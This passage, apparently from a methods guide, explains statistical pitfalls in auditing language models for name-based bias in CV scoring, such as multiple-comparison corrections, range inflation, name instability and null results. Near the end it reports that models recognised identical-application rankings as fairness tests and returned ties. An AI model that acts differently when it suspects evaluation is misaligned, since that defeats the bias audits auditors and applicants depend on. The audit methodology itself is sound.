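The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so for 12 comparisons a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/12, or about 0.004. This limits the chance of even one false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/12, the next with 0.05 × 2/12, and so on. The largest p-value that falls within its threshold is counted as significant, along with all the smaller ones. If the four smallest are 0.001, 0.006, 0.012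 and 0.030 and the rest are above 0.05, the first three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, but only the first is under Bonferroni.

Another option is to start with a single test of whether any group differs from the others. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends this for comparing several models, treating the test questions as random effects. The same approach works for groups of names, but a significant result doesn't show which group differs.

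The tester must decide before the test which comparisons to correct together for multiple testing. Morla and colleagues corrected 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, and four remained significant. Their original plan would have left six significant, because it counted some overlapping data twice, and a stricter method would have left three. They report all three numbers, so a reader can see how much the result depends on the correction.

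### The range over six groups

Studies that compare several groups often report the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This range tends to grow with the number of groups even if a model ignores names, because scores vary by chance and more groups make extreme scores more likely. Morla and colleagues found that they had overlooked this in an earlier draft of their own paper. They had compared the range across six groups with the difference between two runs on the same input, and had interpreted a range about 2.4 times as large as substantial bias.

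If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, two draws differ by $1.128\sigma$ on average, and the range of six draws averages $2.534\sigma$. The ratio is

$$\frac{2.534}{1.128} \approx 2.25$$

so chance alone accounts for nearly all of the 2.4. The factor depends on the number of groups:

| Groups | Expected range divided by expected two-run difference |
|---|---|
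| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.73 |

Dividing the CV test's three cultural groups by gender gives six groups. If two runs under the same name differ by 2 points on average, and each group contributes one score, the highest and lowest of the six scores will differ by about 4.5 points even without any bias.

Yes-or-no answers have the same problem. If 10% of a model's answers are yes, two calls produce different answers 18% of the time, but six calls produce both answers 47% of the time, or 2.6 times as often.

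The tester can divide the observed ratio by the factor in the table. Morla and colleagues prefer to build a six-value range from repeated calls, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. In their new data, 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt had an uncorrected ratio above 1, but only ten had a corrected ratio above 1, so most of the apparent bias had come from the mismatch. The method fails when a model nearly always repeats its answer, because the noise in the denominator is then close to zero.

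A range can also miss a small bias that always runs in the same direction. To find one, the researchers shuffled the six group labels within each profile thousands of times and checked whether the group averages differed more under the true labels. This revealed the four hiring results in which White men's names scored lowest, though the top and bottom groups were only 1.44 to 2.67 points apart on a 100-point scale. The tests involved Claude Sonnet, Claude Fable and Llama 3.1 8B in 2026. With five names per group, the design can't separate the effect of the group from that of the particular names.

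Repeated calls under one name measure only call noise, so they can't show how much results vary between names. A placebo comparison can help. The tester splits the fifty Anglo-American names at random into two halves, measures the gap between them, and repeats this with many different splits. These gaps show how far apart two lists can be when they signal the same group. Because each half has only 25 names, the placebo gaps will vary about 1.4 times as much as a gap between two full lists.

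### Instability without a direction

In the illustrative case with $\sigma_b = 4$, two names from the same group differ by about 4.5 points on average. An applicant could lose a job because of a difference that large, even if the gap between the groups is zero. The variation between names is therefore a result as well as a source of error. Abdullah X mentions JobFair, an earlier hiring benchmark that measures bias in the level of scores separately from bias in their spread.

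Nghiem and colleagues found instability of this kind in their study of nearly a million résumé summaries. Each summary had three factual sentences and an evaluative one about how well the applicant suited the job. The applicants' first names came from a pool of 320, with 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma (both 2024), then acted as recruiters and scored applicants' fit from 1 to 10. Each score was based on the whole résumé, the full summary or only the evaluative sentence.

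The table uses summaries written by Gemma. It shows how often two versions of the same application, differing only in the name, fell on opposite sides of a cut-off of 6:

| What the recruiter model saw | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Whole résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Evaluative sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |

When the models scored whole résumés, some groups did significantly better than others on average. When the models were given only the evaluative sentence, the differences between groups were negligible, but changing the name changed more decisions than it did with whole résumés. An auditor who compared only averages would have chosen the less stable procedure.

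Not all of these changes are due to names, since each version of a summary also came from a new call to the model. The researchers therefore had the model generate every summary twice under the same name, with different random seeds. When a name swap caused an unusually large shift in the evaluative wording, changing only the seed also caused a large shift in 72% to 88% of cases. Among all cases, only 18% to 21% shifted that much with the seed. Name swaps therefore caused large shifts mostly in summaries that were already unstable. This suggests the company could add an inexpensive safeguard by scoring each real CV twice and sending it to a human recruiter if the scores differ widely.

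### When three name lists agree

A tester might hope to confirm a result by repeating the probe with another list. Tonneau and colleagues did this with three American lists that had few names in common, as part of their comparison of cues over 14.8 million prompts. For each request for advice, they measured how far a cue changed the model's answer compared with the same request without a cue. They then correlated these changes across requests, averaging over Llama-3.1 8B (2024), OLMo2 7B (2024) and GPT-5.2 (2025):

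| Cues for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from two different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from two datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The 0.99 correlation between lists for the same group is weaker support for the name lists than it seems, because the changes for Black and White names also correlated at about 0.99. Much of the shared change probably came from adding a note with any name at all.

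A constant difference also doesn't affect correlation. Suppose any name adds 3 points to a weak CV's score and takes 3 points off a strong one's, and a Chinese name takes a further 2 points off every CV. The score changes for Anglo-American and Chinese names then have a correlation of 1, despite the 2-point gap. Two name lists for the same group can also correlate perfectly but give different gaps, so the tester should compare the gaps directly.

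Three lists could produce the same gap and still share a bias, because all three contain only the names most strongly associated with each group. They leave out the many Black Americans whose names are also common among White Americans. Agreement between the lists would show that the result doesn't depend on which strongly associated names were chosen. To find out whether the result holds for the whole group, the tester needs to draw names in proportion to how many members have them.

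With other cues, the measured direction of bias was often different. For each combination of task and model, Tonneau and colleagues used the direction found with most cues as the reference. An audit with a single cue would have contradicted that reference in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Dialect contradicted it in six of nine combinations and earlier conversations in five, while names rarely did. The majority isn't necessarily right, because people who reveal their background through dialect may really be treated differently from people who reveal it through a name. The researchers recommend reporting results for each cue separately instead of pooling them.

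### Reading a null result

Vohra and Ravikiran report the most thorough null result. They put 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, on 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage. Five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked it against others. For each domain and response format, the study compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's. None of these 36 planned contrasts was significant after correction.

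Even so, not all 36 differences were close to zero. In lending, profiles with Black names scored 0.045 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. This implies a p-value of about 0.002, which would be convincing in a study with one comparison. With 36 comparisons, a single small p-value must be below about 0.0014 to remain significant after correction. The difference is tiny on a five-point scale, but the evidence for it is stronger than "no significant difference" suggests.

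The researchers added artificial biases to the triage rankings to show that their test could have detected a real one. The test estimated an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller disparity included zero, so the test could easily miss one that small.

They also used equivalence tests. In these, the tester chooses in advance the smallest gap that would matter, and concludes that there is no such gap only if the whole 90% interval lies within that margin. Their margin for rankings was 0.067 positions, the largest penalty in an earlier study of charitable aid. With 3,000 extra requests, they could rule out a penalty above 0.052 positions for Black names in hiring. In lending and triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they might have missed a penalty of 0.067. The hiring bound comes from the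 regression that treats the names as fixed, so it is most reliable for the 40 names tested.

Suppose the company decides that a gap of 1 point in the CV test would matter. With 50 names per group, the 90% interval extends 1.4 points on each side, so even a measured gap of zero couldn't rule out a true gap of 1 point. Ruling that out would take about 100 names per group, with 20 calls per name.

A weak signal also makes a null result more likely. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a résumé experiment with human employers, points out that any weakening of a name's signal pulls the estimated gap towards zero. It cites Gaddis's tests of the four Black surnames it used, in which people read a Black first name as Black 75% of the time on its own and 82.5% of the time with a Black surname, on average. If employers penalised only the applicants they took to be Black, by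 4 percentage points, the measured gap would be 3.0 points with the first name alone and 3.3 points with the surname added. A null result therefore needs to be accompanied by a test of how people perceive the names.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked for a ranking of four identical applications under names from different racial groups, the models returned a tie every time, as they did when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Asked later what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. Such ties don't show how a model would rank real applicants, whose CVs are never identical. The models never gave that description after scoring applications one at a time, which is a good reason to test the CV-scoring assistant that way.

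A null result with a narrow interval means that a gap larger than the interval allows is unlikely for names like those tested, with the same prompts, CVs and model version. The model could still be unstable for individual applicants, or respond to dialect, schools or other cues.

### What to disclose

Another person can rebuild and judge a name list only if the report includes the following:

| Part of the test | What to disclose |
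|---|---|
| Names | Every full name exactly as it appeared, in every script |
| Source | Country, birth years, cut-off, licence and download date |
| Selection | Whether each name or each person had an equal chance, and which names the tester removed and why |
| Cultural label | Definition of the group, and the score or judgement behind each label |
| Gender label | Gender share with its country, period and number of bearers |
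| Spelling | Attested form or conversion standard, with variants |
| Other signals | Perception results, class ratings, frequency and token counts |
| Assignment | Which names appeared on which CVs, in which prompts and in what order |
| Model | Full identifier, version returned, settings and dates of the calls |
| Analysis | Names per group, calls per name, $\sigma_b$, $\sigma_w$, refusals, every comparison made and the method of correction |

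An error in Vohra and Ravikiran's study shows why a report should state which names were assigned to which applications. When they reworded the instructions, profiles with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. The schedule had put those names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with White names. On shared applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

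It is easy to lose track of which model version produced each response. Facchini didn't save this information in 2025, and a year later OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to check. Only the original code shows which GPT-4.1 snapshot the study requested. The prompts were saved in a file, so the later audit could at least repeat them exactly.

The report should also publish the score from every call, with the name attached, as long as the names don't come from the company's own applicants. Readers can then calculate the variation between names. If they find a mislabelled name, like Rajesh in the list of Arab names, they can remove it and see whether the gap changes.
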